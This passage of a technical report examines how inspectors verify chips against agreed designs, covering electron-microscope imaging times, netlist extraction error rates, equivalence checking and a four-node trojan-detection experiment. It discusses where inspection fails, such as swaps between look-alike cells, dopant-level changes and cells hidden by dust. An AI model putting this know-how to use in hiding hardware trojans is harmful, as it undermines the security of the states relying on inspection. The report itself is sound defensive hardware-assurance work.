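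Imaging through the back of the chip requires infrared light with a wavelength of at least 1 µm, which the same lens focuses to a spot of 0.44 µm or more. The instrument in *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* also scans its light across the chip point by point. At the usual speed of such systems, covering a whole chip would take between several hours and tens of days, so this kind of optical imaging isn't necessarily faster than imaging with an electron beam.

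Imaging a chip from the front with light also lets technicians stop removing material earlier at each layer. According to Torrance and James, an electron microscope needs the insulation around the wires removed, but optical images look best with this transparent insulation left on.

A 250 nm process would let two states designing a module together inspect it with an optical microscope, which is much cheaper than an electron microscope and which both could easily obtain. But at the densities that CMP lists, a circuit takes about five times as much area at 250 nm as at 130 nm. Most of the mature nodes now under discussion (180, 130 and 90 nm) have features too small for an optical microscope to resolve. Kimura and colleagues also considered X-rays, which can resolve 50 nm in a laboratory and less than 15 nm at a synchrotron, but found the imaging times excessive.

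### Microscopes with many beams

A microscope with a single electron beam can collect data only so fast, for two reasons given in an abstract published by SPIE, an optics society. Electrons repel one another, which limits the speed at a given resolution, and the detectors and the electronics that steer the beam have speed limits too.

Multi-beam microscopes shorten imaging time by scanning many beams over the chip in parallel, each with its own detector. *Speed revolution*, a page by the German manufacturer ZEISS, describes a 91-beam model that images 1 cm² in about three hours with 3.5 nm pixels. ZEISS lists an earlier 91-beam model at about six hours.

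At 2 µs per pixel, a single beam would need 189 days to image the same area. The newer model is about 1,500 times faster because it has 91 beams and a much shorter dwell time, which works out at about 0.12 µs per pixel. If inspectors needed 2 µs per pixel to get a clean image, the machine would take two days instead of three hours.

*A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* (Nickell and Zeidler, 2019) describes a version with 331 beams, also from ZEISS. It recorded 1.7 billion pixels of a graphics processor, whose upper layers had been stripped, in 0.6 seconds with a pixel size of 5 nm. The dwell time again works out at about 0.12 µs. At that rate, 1 cm² would take 24 minutes, not counting overlaps or movement between images.

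Such speeds would remove much of the difference in imaging time between nodes. At the rate of the newer 91-beam model, scanning a full 5 mm² die at 28 nm would take about four minutes per layer instead of four days. Even at 2 µs per pixel, it would take about an hour. Removing each layer would then probably take longer than photographing it, and imaging time alone would give a state with access to such a machine little reason to choose a mature node. A state with only single-beam microscopes would still face the longer times.

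Software may also shorten single-beam scans. In *SPARSE*, Reclik, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) scan a surface quickly, use software to pick out places that may be of interest, and rescan only those in detail. When they looked for damage in steel, they found 99 percent of the damaged sites in about 58 percent of the usual time, or 95 percent of them in 19 percent of the time. Inspectors comparing a chip with its layout could rescan suspicious cells in the same way. This method suits netlist extraction less well, because almost every part of a chip contains wires or cells that inspectors have to record. Missing 1 percent of sites is also more serious when an adversary has chosen where to put the change.

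### How much data the images produce

Each pixel usually takes one byte, so data size is proportional to the pixel count. One layer of the 5 mm² die produces 8 GB at 130 nm and 172 GB at 28 nm. Before overlaps, the totals are 112 GB for the 14 layers at 130 nm and 3.8 TB for the 22 layers at 28 nm. As with imaging time, most of the increase comes from the larger circuit that fits on the 28 nm die. The original 900,000 gates would produce about 10 GB per layer at 28 nm.

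Published scans fall in this range. Courbon's single layer came to 22.7 GB, so he had to plan how to fit the image into a computer's working memory. In *Capturing Die Layout of Obsolete ASIC Using Extreme Field of View SEM*, Gazda, Jachniewicz and colleagues photographed several layers of an old 10 × 10 mm chip to document and recreate it. Each layer took about 10,000 images of 4,000 × 4,000 pixels and nearly 100 GB of storage. They give the resolution as about 10 nm, but that many images can cover the die only if the pixels are about 25 nm wide. Pixels 10 nm wide would have required more than 60,000 images and about 1 TB per layer.

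Shortening the dwell time does not reduce the amount of data, and a multi-beam microscope produces it much faster. ZEISS gives a rate of about 3 TB per hour for its newer 91-beam model. Zhang and colleagues, who worked on a US intelligence research programme, put a cabinet of processors and storage next to a ZEISS multi-beam microscope to process the images as they arrived. By their count, a single layer of a 1 cm² die requires about a million images at a pixel size of 4 nm, and the software has to align all of them before anyone can trace a wire across the chip.

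## Turning images into a gate-level netlist

Once inspectors have photographed every layer, they have to convert the images into a list of gates and connections. Software does most of this work, and people correct its mistakes.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch the images | Overlapping images of one layer | One large picture of each layer | An image sits out of place, so a wire seems to break or to join its neighbour |
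| Align the layers | One picture per layer | A stack in which the layers line up | A via seems to touch the wrong wire |
| Label the features | The stack | Outlines of wires, vias and transistors | The software misses a via or merges two wires |
| Recognise the cells | Images of the lowest layers | The type and position of every cell | The software confuses two similar cells |
| Trace the connections | Outlines and cell positions | A list of which cells connect to which | One wrong label splits a signal or joins two |
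| Write the netlist | Cells and connections | A file that other software can analyse | Some gates have missing or conflicting inputs |

### From separate images to a list of gates

Stitching software compares the overlap between two neighbouring images and finds the shift at which they match best. Small errors add up across a layer. If every image lands 5 nm too far to the right of the one before, the hundredth is about 500 nm out of place, almost four times the width of a 130 nm line. To limit this drift, the software then adjusts many images together, a step that Karadağ and colleagues call global stitching.

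To align two layers, the software finds points that appear in both images and warps one image until the points coincide. The alignment error must stay below half the wire pitch (the distance at which wires repeat), because at that error the software can't determine which of two wires a via touches. That limit is 100 nm on STMicroelectronics' 65 nm process, 40 nm on Intel's 22 nm process and 10 nm at the current "2 nm" node.

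Labelling, which researchers call segmentation, means deciding which pixels belong to a wire, a via or a transistor. The simplest programs treat every pixel above a certain brightness as metal, while newer ones use machine learning. Software can then check the result against the factory's design rules, since a wire narrower than the factory allows is probably a labelling error.

The software identifies cells by comparing parts of the image with reference pictures of every cell in the library. A match also shows where the cell's inputs and outputs are. Inspectors without a library have to build one from patterns that recur in the images, or identify individual transistors and work out what each group computes. Asadi describes a method in which software condenses the layout of each gate into a short description and looks it up in a database.

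The software then follows each wire from a cell's output, through vias and other layers, to the inputs it drives. If the software started from transistors instead of cells, it has to assemble larger functions afterwards. Reed (2019), writing for the chip company Tekmos, gives the example of a NAND gate that drives only one particular type of compound gate. Together they form an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, call the resulting netlist "flat" because it isn't divided into functional blocks.

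### Why errors set the real cost

Microscopes and computers can run overnight, but a person often has to correct the software's mistakes. Missing a via puts an open circuit (a broken connection) in the netlist, unless a second via joins the same two wires, and merging two wires puts in a short circuit. Either error at first looks the same as a malicious change to the chip.

The expected number of faults is

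E = N × e

where N is the number of features the software has to read and e is the share it reads wrongly. Suppose a circuit has a million gates, each with four transistors and four vias. If the software misreads one via in 100,000, the netlist contains 40 faults that someone has to find among 4 million vias. If errors occur independently, the chance of a netlist without any is e⁻⁴⁰ (here e is the constant 2.718), which is practically zero. Even a 50 percent chance of a flawless netlist would require an error rate below one in 5.8 million.

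The next table again assumes one via per transistor and uses the gate densities given earlier for STMicroelectronics' processes. Real chips may have more vias.

| Circuit | Transistors | Faults at 1 in 100,000 | Faults at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm² die at 130 nm | 3.6 million | 36 | 360 |
| 5 mm² die at 28 nm | 60 million | 600 | 6,000 |
| NVIDIA's H100 | 80 billion | 800,000 | 8 million |

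Moving a circuit to another node hardly changes how many features it has, so the number of faults changes only if the error rate does. Filling the same die with more transistors increases the number of faults even if image quality stays the same.

The error rate depends on every earlier step. Karadağ and colleagues describe how uneven stripping leaves residue on a layer, which makes electric charge build up under the beam and degrade the image. Dust can hide a connection altogether. Thin wires that run close together are harder to tell apart, which is the main reason to expect more errors at smaller nodes. Most programs that analyse netlists are designed for error-free ones, so people have to correct the netlist first.

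Software can help locate the faults because, in most digital logic, exactly one gate output drives each wire. An open circuit usually leaves a gate input undriven, and a short circuit usually leaves two outputs driving the same wire. Reed reports that most errors in his company's netlists are open circuits caused by imaging faults, and that standard netlist-checking tools can find them. Engineers then return to the extracted layout to see where the broken wire should go.

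An inspector looking for trojans may erase the evidence of a malicious change if they "repair" every difference so that the netlist matches the agreed design. They have to settle each difference by looking at the images or scanning the chip again. An engineer who is recreating an old chip has more freedom, and can repair a broken wire in whatever way makes the circuit work.

### How accurately software reads the wires

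*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker et al., 2026) adapts an image-labelling model from Meta to find metal wires on chips. The team counted only errors that change the circuit: open circuits, short circuits, missed wires and wires that don't exist. Without further training, Meta's model made 75.6 of these errors per 100 wires. The team trained it on images of seven chips, then tested it on other images of those chips and on images of seven others. The 14 chips were made at process nodes from about 200 nm to 20 nm.

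| Test | Wires | Errors | Error rate | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the seven training chips | 36,413 | 263 | 0.72% | 4.44% |
| Images of seven unfamiliar chips | 15,153 | 838 | 5.53% | 22.25% |
| New images after training on all 14 chips | 19,088 | 119 | 0.62% | Not tested |

These rates are far higher than the one in 100,000 assumed for vias. A circuit of a million gates has at least a million wires, because each gate's output needs at least one, so an error rate of 0.62 percent would mean at least 6,200 faults. The rate for unfamiliar chips would mean about 55,000. Two states that inspect the same design repeatedly could train the software on that design and expect an error rate closer to the lower one.

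One image accounted for 92 of the 263 errors on familiar chips, because the hand-drawn labels used to score the software were slightly misaligned with it. On the unfamiliar chips, many errors came from damage during preparation, such as torn-out vias or stripped metal lines. In rare cases, the people who drew the labels couldn't tell whether two wires touched. Better preparation and better labels would therefore remove some of the errors.

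Gehrmann and colleagues found that their model made more short-circuit errors when images lost detail. One version shrank whole images, often 10,000 pixels or more across, to 1,024 pixels. It made 1,519 of these errors on the familiar chips, compared with 146 for a version that worked on small patches at full detail. Shrinking an image brings neighbouring wires closer together in pixels, and scanning with larger pixels would have the same effect. An inspector who saves time by using coarse pixels may therefore need more time to correct short circuits. The results don't show how the error rate changes with the node, because Gehrmann and colleagues could not disclose details of their chips for legal reasons.

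Computing time is a smaller obstacle. The model takes 0.92 seconds per patch of 512 × 512 pixels on one H100. At that rate, the 8 billion pixels in one layer of the 5 mm² die at 130 nm would take about 8 hours, not counting overlaps between patches, though splitting the patches among several processors could shorten this.

Inspectors could also reduce errors by comparing several samples. Suppose the software reads three dies, misreads 0.62 percent of the wires on each, and takes a majority vote. If the errors are independent, at most about 115 wires in a million will be wrong, instead of 6,200. In practice, the software would probably repeat some mistakes on every die. Voting would also discard a malicious change present on only one die. To find such a change, inspectors would have to examine every disagreement between the dies, and there would be more than 18,000 disagreements in a million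 wires.

A microscope could do much of this checking automatically. Rescanning a square 10 µm wide with 10 nm pixels takes 2 seconds at 2 µs per pixel, so rescanning 6,200 doubtful places would take about three and a half hours, plus the time to move between them. A layer can only be rescanned while it still exists, so inspectors who strip a single die have to finish checking each layer before they remove it. Those who use a separate die for each layer can go back to it later.

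### Training data and the lower layers

Machine learning needs labelled examples, and labelling chip images by hand is slow. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 505 small images of a smart-card chip to train software that generates artificial layouts and matching microscope images. A labelling model trained on 5,000 of the artificial images did better on real images than the same kind of model trained on 350 real ones.

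An existing algorithm had labeled the real images with an accuracy of 99 percent on metal, 94 percent on doped regions and 86 percent on polysilicon, the material of the transistor gates, so the test measured agreement with imperfect labels. These figures also suggest that metal wires are easier to read than the doped regions and polysilicon, which determine what each cell does.

Lee and colleagues propose that a factory could share such a model with outside inspectors without revealing its layouts. In an agreement between rivals, the inspecting state would also need to be sure that the factory had not trained the model to overlook a particular pattern. If both states hold the layout file, each can train its own model, using the file to produce exact labels. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* describes the first numerical comparison between a layout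 recovered from a chip and the original design file.

### Finding the cells without a library

In *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images*, Zhu, Wilson and colleagues tried to recover a cell library from the layout of only the layer that contains the transistor contacts. Standard cells are arranged in rows of equal height, so their program cuts the image into strips, one per row. It converts each strip into a string of characters and searches for recurring sequences, keeping and modifying the most successful candidates in each round. They tested it on two encryption circuits, AES and DES, each laid out at two nodes with a design kit made for teaching.

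| Circuit | Node | Cell types in the design | Cell types found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 90 nm | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| AES | 32 nm | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| DES | 90 nm | 37 | 34 | 91.9% |
| DES | 32 nm | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |

In the abstract they submitted to the conference, Zhu and colleagues give the share for AES at 32 nm as 92.78 percent instead of 100 percent. The full paper lists all 41 types as found, so the abstract may describe an earlier version of the program.

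Neither figure is much evidence of the node's effect, because the team left the effect of imaging noise to future work. Of the eight cell types the program missed, five appeared only once in the team's design, and the program looks for repetition. The other three were buffers that the program could interpret as combinations of inverters. A trojan might well consist of a cell type that the rest of the chip doesn't use, so this method could miss it. Inspectors with the factory's library avoid the problem, because they can treat any pattern that isn't in the library as suspicious.

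### What published research covers

The broadest survey of these methods, by Karadağ and colleagues, covers 187 papers, 87 of which deal with recovering circuits from chips. Most of those that state a node covered chips made at nodes between 180 nm and 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only the four FinFET papers mentioned earlier covered newer nodes. Another 39 papers didn't state the node. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic and that people will have to correct the output.

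The team also tried to reproduce the published work. They found 30 sets of code, images or other material, obtained 25, and reproduced the main results of seven. All 20 software tools they obtained ran. Most failures to reproduce results came from missing material, such as the images or labels needed to repeat a test. A state therefore could not just download a proven tool chain.

State laboratories may be well ahead of this record. The survey left out technical reports, papers without peer review, and anything not in English, including work published only in Chinese. It also could not include classified work. Of the papers with military funding or affiliations, 10 percent published code or data, compared with 19 percent of papers without military or industry links. Industry is also working on smaller nodes. Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues (2025) describe a German project, with the chipmaker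 Infineon among its partners, that aims to develop a complete process for chips at 40 nm and below.

The survey is thus better evidence of what a competent outsider can do than of what a major power can. The outsider's abilities matter for a mutual inspection because if only one state can read a 10 nm chip, the other has to take its word for the result. Both states can train staff on published methods, but researchers have mostly developed those methods on older nodes.

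An open process would also allow better public research. Chip images are rarely published because they can reveal a company's intellectual property. Karadağ and colleagues argue that researchers can legally publish images together with the correct answers only if both the chip design and the factory's design kit are open. SkyWater's 130 nm process has an open design kit. Two states that built an open design on it could release the images, layout and netlist together, and let outside researchers test their software on the same chip the states want to inspect.

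### Comparing the extracted netlist with the agreed one

If the states have agreed on a layout, software can derive a netlist from it and match each cell in the extracted netlist with the cell at the same position. It then checks that the two have the same type and connections. This works because the factory should have built exactly what the layout contains.

The states may also want to compare the extracted netlist with one generated from the source code. The two can have different gates and still do the same thing. A NAND gate, for example, does the same as an OR gate with both inputs inverted. Equivalence checking establishes whether two circuits always behave alike. For circuits without memory, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, define the condition as

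f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x in {0, 1}ⁿ

where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of the two circuits and x is any combination of n input bits. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. With 64 input bits there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them, and testing a billion per second would take 585 years. The software instead searches by logical deduction for an input that makes the outputs differ.

Most chips also have registers, which store bits from one clock cycle to the next. If the registers in the two netlists correspond, the software can split the problem up. For each register, it takes the logic that determines the next value, traces it back to other registers or to the chip's inputs, and compares that piece with its counterpart. The check can end in three ways:

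- The software proves that the two pieces are equivalent.
- It finds an input for which they differ. This shows which part of the chip to look at again.
- It runs out of time, which proves nothing.

Tang and colleagues note that an earlier tool reported two circuits as equivalent if it hadn't found a difference before its time limit. An inspector who accepted such a result could pass an altered chip. Circuits with many multiplications are especially hard to check, and a verification module that signs its reports may contain large multipliers. The difficulty largely disappears when the two netlists have nearly the same structure, because the software can match them piece by piece instead of analyzing the whole multiplier at once.

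A proof of equivalence depends on correct cell labels. If the software gives the usual label to a look-alike cell with a different function, the proof applies to a circuit that isn't on the chip. Equivalence checking also ignores anything that never affects an output. An added circuit that leaks a key through small changes in power consumption could pass, but comparing the cells and connections directly with the agreed layout would expose it. Inspectors who have that layout should therefore do the direct comparison first.

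### Understanding a chip without an agreed design

Reading an unfamiliar chip is much harder, partly because inspectors may not know what its cells do. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) gave every cell type in a 43-gate circuit a false label. They then narrowed the possible interpretations using simulation and knowledge of how the circuit had been processed, but 379 remained, whereas the factory's cell library leaves only one.

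When the cell functions are known, AI models can now do much of the interpretation. Efe and colleagues split netlists into the logic that feeds each group of related registers, had language models rewrite each piece as readable source code, and accepted a rewrite only if a checker proved it equivalent. Because a plain copy of the netlist would pass this check, they counted a success only if the code also had more than 60 percent fewer basic logic operations. The method succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. With a low-cost model, the median cost was below a dollar. The final version handled circuits of up to 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered one with 20,794. Tang and colleagues recovered equivalent source code for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest.

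These experiments started from error-free netlists. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) started one step earlier, with layout files whose internal names had been removed. AI agents wrote their own programs to extract the netlists from these files. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 turned the layout of a circuit with about 1,900 gates into source code in under ten minutes, and the code matched the original in more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. During the extraction, the model found that some wires had nothing driving them, traced the problem to a metal layer it had left out, and corrected the mistake. Extracting a netlist is therefore routine once the shapes on every layer are known exactly, and the hard part is getting those shapes from a physical chip.

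Understanding what a circuit does still matters for finding weaknesses in the agreed design itself, because comparing a chip with that design cannot reveal them. Zhou and colleagues also planted eight defects in a circuit of 2,072 cells, laid out with SkyWater's 130 nm kit. They gave agents a full specification and asked them to write tests that would expose the defects. GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in three of five valid attempts when it started from the netlist and in two of four when it started from the layout. Across all versions of the task and both models tested, 26 of the 29 failed attempts missed at least one defect in a hidden set used for grading. The defects in that set affected behaviour that random testing rarely triggers, which is also where a malicious designer would hide a weakness.

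## Comparing a chip with its layout on four nodes

Puschner and colleagues compared a single layer of each of four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, with the chip's layout. They published the images and software. Their experiment is one of the few public tests of how such a comparison depends on the process node.

### How the experiment worked

Moos had designed the four chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team held both the chips and their layout files. Nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. He made ten changes to each file, at random positions. The altered file shows filler in four places where the chip has a logic cell, and a different logic cell of the same size in six others. An inspector sees the same differences as if a factory had added four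 cells to the chip and swapped six.

The 40 changes affected about 0.001 percent of the 3.4 million cells in the four files. The rest of the team had to find them without knowing where they were or exactly what to look for.

The researchers milled away most of the silicon from the back of each die and etched off the rest with choline hydroxide, exposing the underside of the cells. In the images, a logic cell has a pattern of bright dots, which are the ends of the vias that connect its transistors to the wires above. Filler cells have no dots.

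Software joined the images and laid the file's coordinates over them. Rotating and scaling the coordinates wasn't enough, because stitching errors had distorted the joined picture into a slight trapezoid. The software had to stretch the coordinates to fit the four corners, and operators then corrected smaller offsets by hand. After that, the software cut out a picture of each cell and applied one of two tests:

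- Where the file has filler, it searched for vias. Any it found suggested an added logic cell.
- Where the file has a logic cell, it compared the picture with a reference picture of the same cell type. If the whole pictures were too similar to settle the matter, it compared only the vias.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the layout file | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
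| Area compared | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for swapped cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Computing time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

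Puschner and colleagues found every change except three of the swapped cells at 28 nm. The software also flagged 517 unaltered cells. Steffen Becker, a member of the team, said in an interview with the trade fair COMPAMED that people could quickly sort out such false alarms by eye. If each takes half a minute, checking the 360 false alarms on the 28 nm chip would take three hours.

Ten changes per chip is a small test. On the three larger nodes, the team found all 18 swapped cells, but a method that misses 15 percent of such swaps would still find all 18 about one time in 20.

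### Imaging effort per area and per cell

Dividing the imaging times by the areas and the cell counts shows how the effort changed from node to node.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells per mm² | 217,000 | 309,000 | 872,000 | 1,526,000 |
| Imaging time per mm² | 16 hours | 12 hours | 50 hours | 37 hours |
| Imaging time per cell | 0.27 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 0.21 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

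The 28 nm chip took 2.3 times as long per square millimetre as the 90 nm chip, but only a third as long per cell, because it has seven times as many cells in each square millimetre. This fits the earlier finding that imaging time depends mainly on the size of the circuit.

The figures don't support a more exact scaling law. If the team had shrunk their pixels in proportion to the node name and kept the same dwell time, the time per square millimetre would have risen tenfold between 90 nm and 28 nm. They probably used relatively coarser pixels or a shorter dwell time on the smallest chip. If they had also spent 0.27 seconds per cell on that chip, the scan would have taken 110 hours instead of 36. Scan settings can easily affect the time more than the node does, as Asadi's scanning times for a 130 nm chip show.

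The size of the published dataset gives a rough idea of the settings. The unpacked files take up 300.3 GiB, according to emsec's *ChipSuite*, the page for the team's software. If nearly all of that is images with one byte per pixel, the four scans recorded about 320 billion pixels in 146 hours, or one every 1.6 µs, including the time the microscope took to move between images. With the team's 10 percent overlaps, the average pixel would be about 5 nm wide if the images covered only the compared area, and wider if they covered more.

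The scan of the 65 nm chip, at least, covered more than the compared cells, which fill only part of the picture that Ruhr University Bochum published. That picture consists of 4,225 images, each of which took about 20 seconds. The times per square millimetre are therefore too high for that chip, and perhaps for the others.

The cell counts probably include filler cells as well as logic cells. The layout files list both kinds, and the university puts the number of standard cells examined at more than 1.5 million, less than half of the 3.4 million in the files. If the other cells are filler, imaging took an average of about 0.35 seconds per logic cell, compared with 0.15 seconds per cell of either kind. The comparison between nodes would also change if some of the chips contain a larger share of filler than others.

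### Whether the node caused the missed cells

Puschner and colleagues suggested two reasons for the three misses at 28 nm: the images were noisier, and the 28 nm cell library was larger, so more of its cells might look alike. A better microscope, which Becker describes as a multi-million-dollar investment, would help with the noise but not with cells that look the same.

Dorschel and colleagues went back to the same images to separate the two. For each cell type, they took 50 examples, lined them up, and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed nearly all the noise and left a clean pattern for each type. They then compared the patterns of every two types that have the same width but different functions, using the score

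s = m ÷ n

where n is the total number of vias in the two cells and m is how many of them have a partner in the same position. Two cells with 16 vias between them, 12 of which match, score 0.75. A score of 1 means that nobody can tell the cells apart by their vias, however good the microscope.

They also used the patterns to search again for Moos's swapped cells. Their software flagged a cell if its vias matched another cell type clearly better than the type named in the file.

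| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| Average similarity score | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs of cell types that score 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cells on the chip that belong to such a pair | 8,298 | 0 | 31 | 9,631 |

The new method found the three cells that the first had missed, so the 28 nm images did contain enough information to detect them. But because of the noise in those images, the simple method of picking out bright spots no longer worked, and finding the vias took a laptop about 20 hours, compared with one hour at 90 nm. Manual review took two to four hours at every node.

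At 65 nm, the new method did much worse than the old one because bright flaws in the images looked like vias. The old method, which compares whole images, had produced only six false alarms at this node. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two methods together, since they fail for different reasons.

Most look-alike cells have opposite outputs. An XNOR gate outputs the opposite of an XOR (exclusive-or) gate, and an inverter outputs the opposite of a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Swapping one for the other can change what a circuit does without changing the via pattern. Moos chose his replacements at random, so he was unlikely to pick such a pair, but a knowledgeable adversary would look for one. The finding that inspectors caught every swap at 90 nm is therefore weaker than it seems.

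Dorschel and colleagues conclude that cells become harder to tell apart as features shrink, and predict that the trend will continue below 28 nm. They suspect that tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns. The evidence for a trend is weak, since they studied one library per node and only the 28 nm library stands out. The 40 nm library has fewer similar pairs than either of the older ones. Dorschel and colleagues also cite a study of a 55 nm library that found no identical via patterns.

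The last row of the table, which adds up the counts for each cell type, supports the same conclusion. The single look-alike pair at 90 nm makes up 1.8 percent of all cells on that chip, while the five pairs at 28 nm make up 0.7 percent. An adversary who wanted to swap cells invisibly would have had plenty of targets on the 90 nm chip and almost none on the 40 nm chip. The cells a design uses seem to matter at least as much as the node.

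Designers can avoid the problem by leaving out the cells that look alike. When Dorschel and colleagues laid out a small processor at 28 nm without the nine cell types in the five pairs, its area increased by 0.013 percent, its power use increased by 0.022 percent, and its timing changed by 0.047 percent. An adversary could still insert one of the omitted cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Two states designing a module together could find the look-alikes before manufacture, because the factory's design kit shows where each cell's vias are. They would need to do this only once per cell library.

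Without such a ban, photographing more layers may not be enough. Dorschel and colleagues expect images of the lowest metal layer to distinguish some of the similar pairs, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nm. But they expect little or no visible difference in that layer between the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nm, so netlist extraction could also assign these gates the wrong function.

### What a single layer leaves out

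The comparison covered only cells, so it would have missed rerouted wires in the higher metal layers. Puschner, Moos and colleagues describe the simplified layout files in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. The files contain only the outline and type of each cell, and only for the part of the chip built from standard cells. Inspectors of a real module would also have to check its memory blocks, its analogue circuits and the ring of pads at its edge.

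Becker considers added cells the most likely form of trojan because adding working circuitry usually requires them. The team found all 16 added cells, on every node. Inspecting one layer therefore works well against an adversary who needs extra logic, but much less well against one who only needs to reroute a few existing wires.

Dust and debris covered 161 cells on the four chips and caused almost a third of the false alarms. A speck of a given size hides more cells at a smaller process node. One that covers 100 µm² would hide about 22 cells at 90 nm and about 150 at 28 nm. Puschner told the university that a single speck or hair could obscure a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

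A cell hidden by dust is worse for an inspector than a false alarm, because nobody has examined the hidden cell. The simplest remedy is to photograph a second chip, since dust will rarely cover the same cell on both. Becker expects a clean room and a microscope designed for chip images would raise the detection rate.

### Changes in doping

Ordinary images don't show changes in doping. Dorschel and colleagues cite *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Georg Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, which describes trojans made through such changes. These trojans can also escape electrical tests.

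A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied with *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, which showed that suitable electron-microscope images can reveal differences in doping. A region's brightness depends partly on its electrical state, because the beam charges different materials by different amounts and the charge affects how many electrons reach the detector. Two regions of the same shape but different doping can therefore appear in different shades.

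*He-ion beam imaging for accurate hardware trojan detection* reports that in electron images of one polished sample, filler cells and heavily doped silicon were both visible but hard to tell apart by shade. An adversary could then replace filler with working silicon, or the reverse, without the change showing in the image. The paper reports trying a helium ion beam instead. Puschner and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for vias, which filler lacks.

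Dorschel and colleagues expect a whole-chip search to be expensive because of the extra preparation, microscope time and ruined samples. They left doping changes out of their tests.

A doping change doesn't show in an ordinary image at any node, because it leaves the shapes unchanged. The node probably does affect how hard the change is to find with special imaging. Doped regions are larger on an older chip, so each covers more pixels of the same size, and an inspector can average over those pixels to bring out a faint difference in shade. The four-node experiment included no doping changes, so it can't show how large this advantage is.

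Two states could limit the work by searching only the circuits where a small change would do the most damage, such as the one that generates random numbers for a module's keys. Principe's team told the two main types of doping apart over an area two-thirds the size of the one Puschner and colleagues compared at 28 nm, though some malicious changes may alter only the amount of doping, not the type.

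### Faster and gentler comparisons

The Bochum scans have about 95,000 pixels per cell, if the estimate from the dataset's size is right. That is far more than in Courbon's coarse scan, so inspectors might finish much sooner with larger pixels. How large the pixels can be depends on the cell library, since distinguishing two cells that differ by one via requires a sharper image than distinguishing two with quite different patterns.

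Vashistha and colleagues compared each suspect chip with a trusted one, which makes a layout file unnecessary. This also cancels out many of the manufacturing and imaging effects that make a real chip look different from its layout. But two states that distrust the factory have no chip they both trust. They would first have to check one against the layout, which would destroy it and leave only its images as the reference.

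Infrared cameras leave the chip intact but give much coarser images. Huang tested such a camera in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023). His image of a chip 3.9 mm wide has 1.67 µm pixels. A typical logic cell at 28 nm is about 0.8 µm tall, or half a pixel. His sharpest image, of a 55 nm chip, has 1.13 µm pixels, which is about as fine as the light he used allows. A cell on that chip would be little more than one pixel tall.

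Older nodes would help here. If cell height grows in proportion to the node name, a 130 nm cell is about 3.7 µm tall, or a little over three of Huang's smallest pixels. That resolution is too coarse to show a cell's function, but it might be enough to distinguish a group of logic cells from filler. If so, states could check every module they install for sizeable additions and use the electron microscope on only a few samples. Nobody has shown this in the four-node experiment or in Huang's images.

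### Leaving no room for added circuitry

Designers can also try to make trojans harder to insert. An added circuit needs free space on the die and free paths for its wires, so a layout with neither should be difficult to alter. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at a 7 nm node that tested this idea. Four teams with a total of 23 chip designers competed to harden a set of layouts. Three experts in chip design and hardware security then tried to insert trojans using several techniques. Even highly optimised layouts had at least some exploitable weaknesses.

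The contest used only layout files for a single node, before any chips were made, so we can't tell from it whether designers would do better at 130 nm. But its results show that two states couldn't rely on a tightly packed layout instead of examining the finished chip.

Tight packing may not be the best use of the designers' effort for a module that inspectors will examine anyway. It mainly hinders additions, and Puschner and colleagues found every addition. Swapping one cell for another of the same size takes no free space, so a full layout does not prevent it. Removing look-alike cells from the design deals with swaps directly, and at 28 nm it added almost no overhead.

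## The cost of inspecting a design and of vouching for a batch

At the rates that US universities charge companies, checking one sample of a small chip against its layout costs roughly $7,000 to $21,000, and extracting the full netlist costs roughly $36,000 to $116,000. Both estimates exclude the work of setting up an inspection for a new manufacturing process. Inspection destroys the chip, so the price per sample also limits how much inspectors can learn about the chips they leave intact.

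### Buying or renting the instruments

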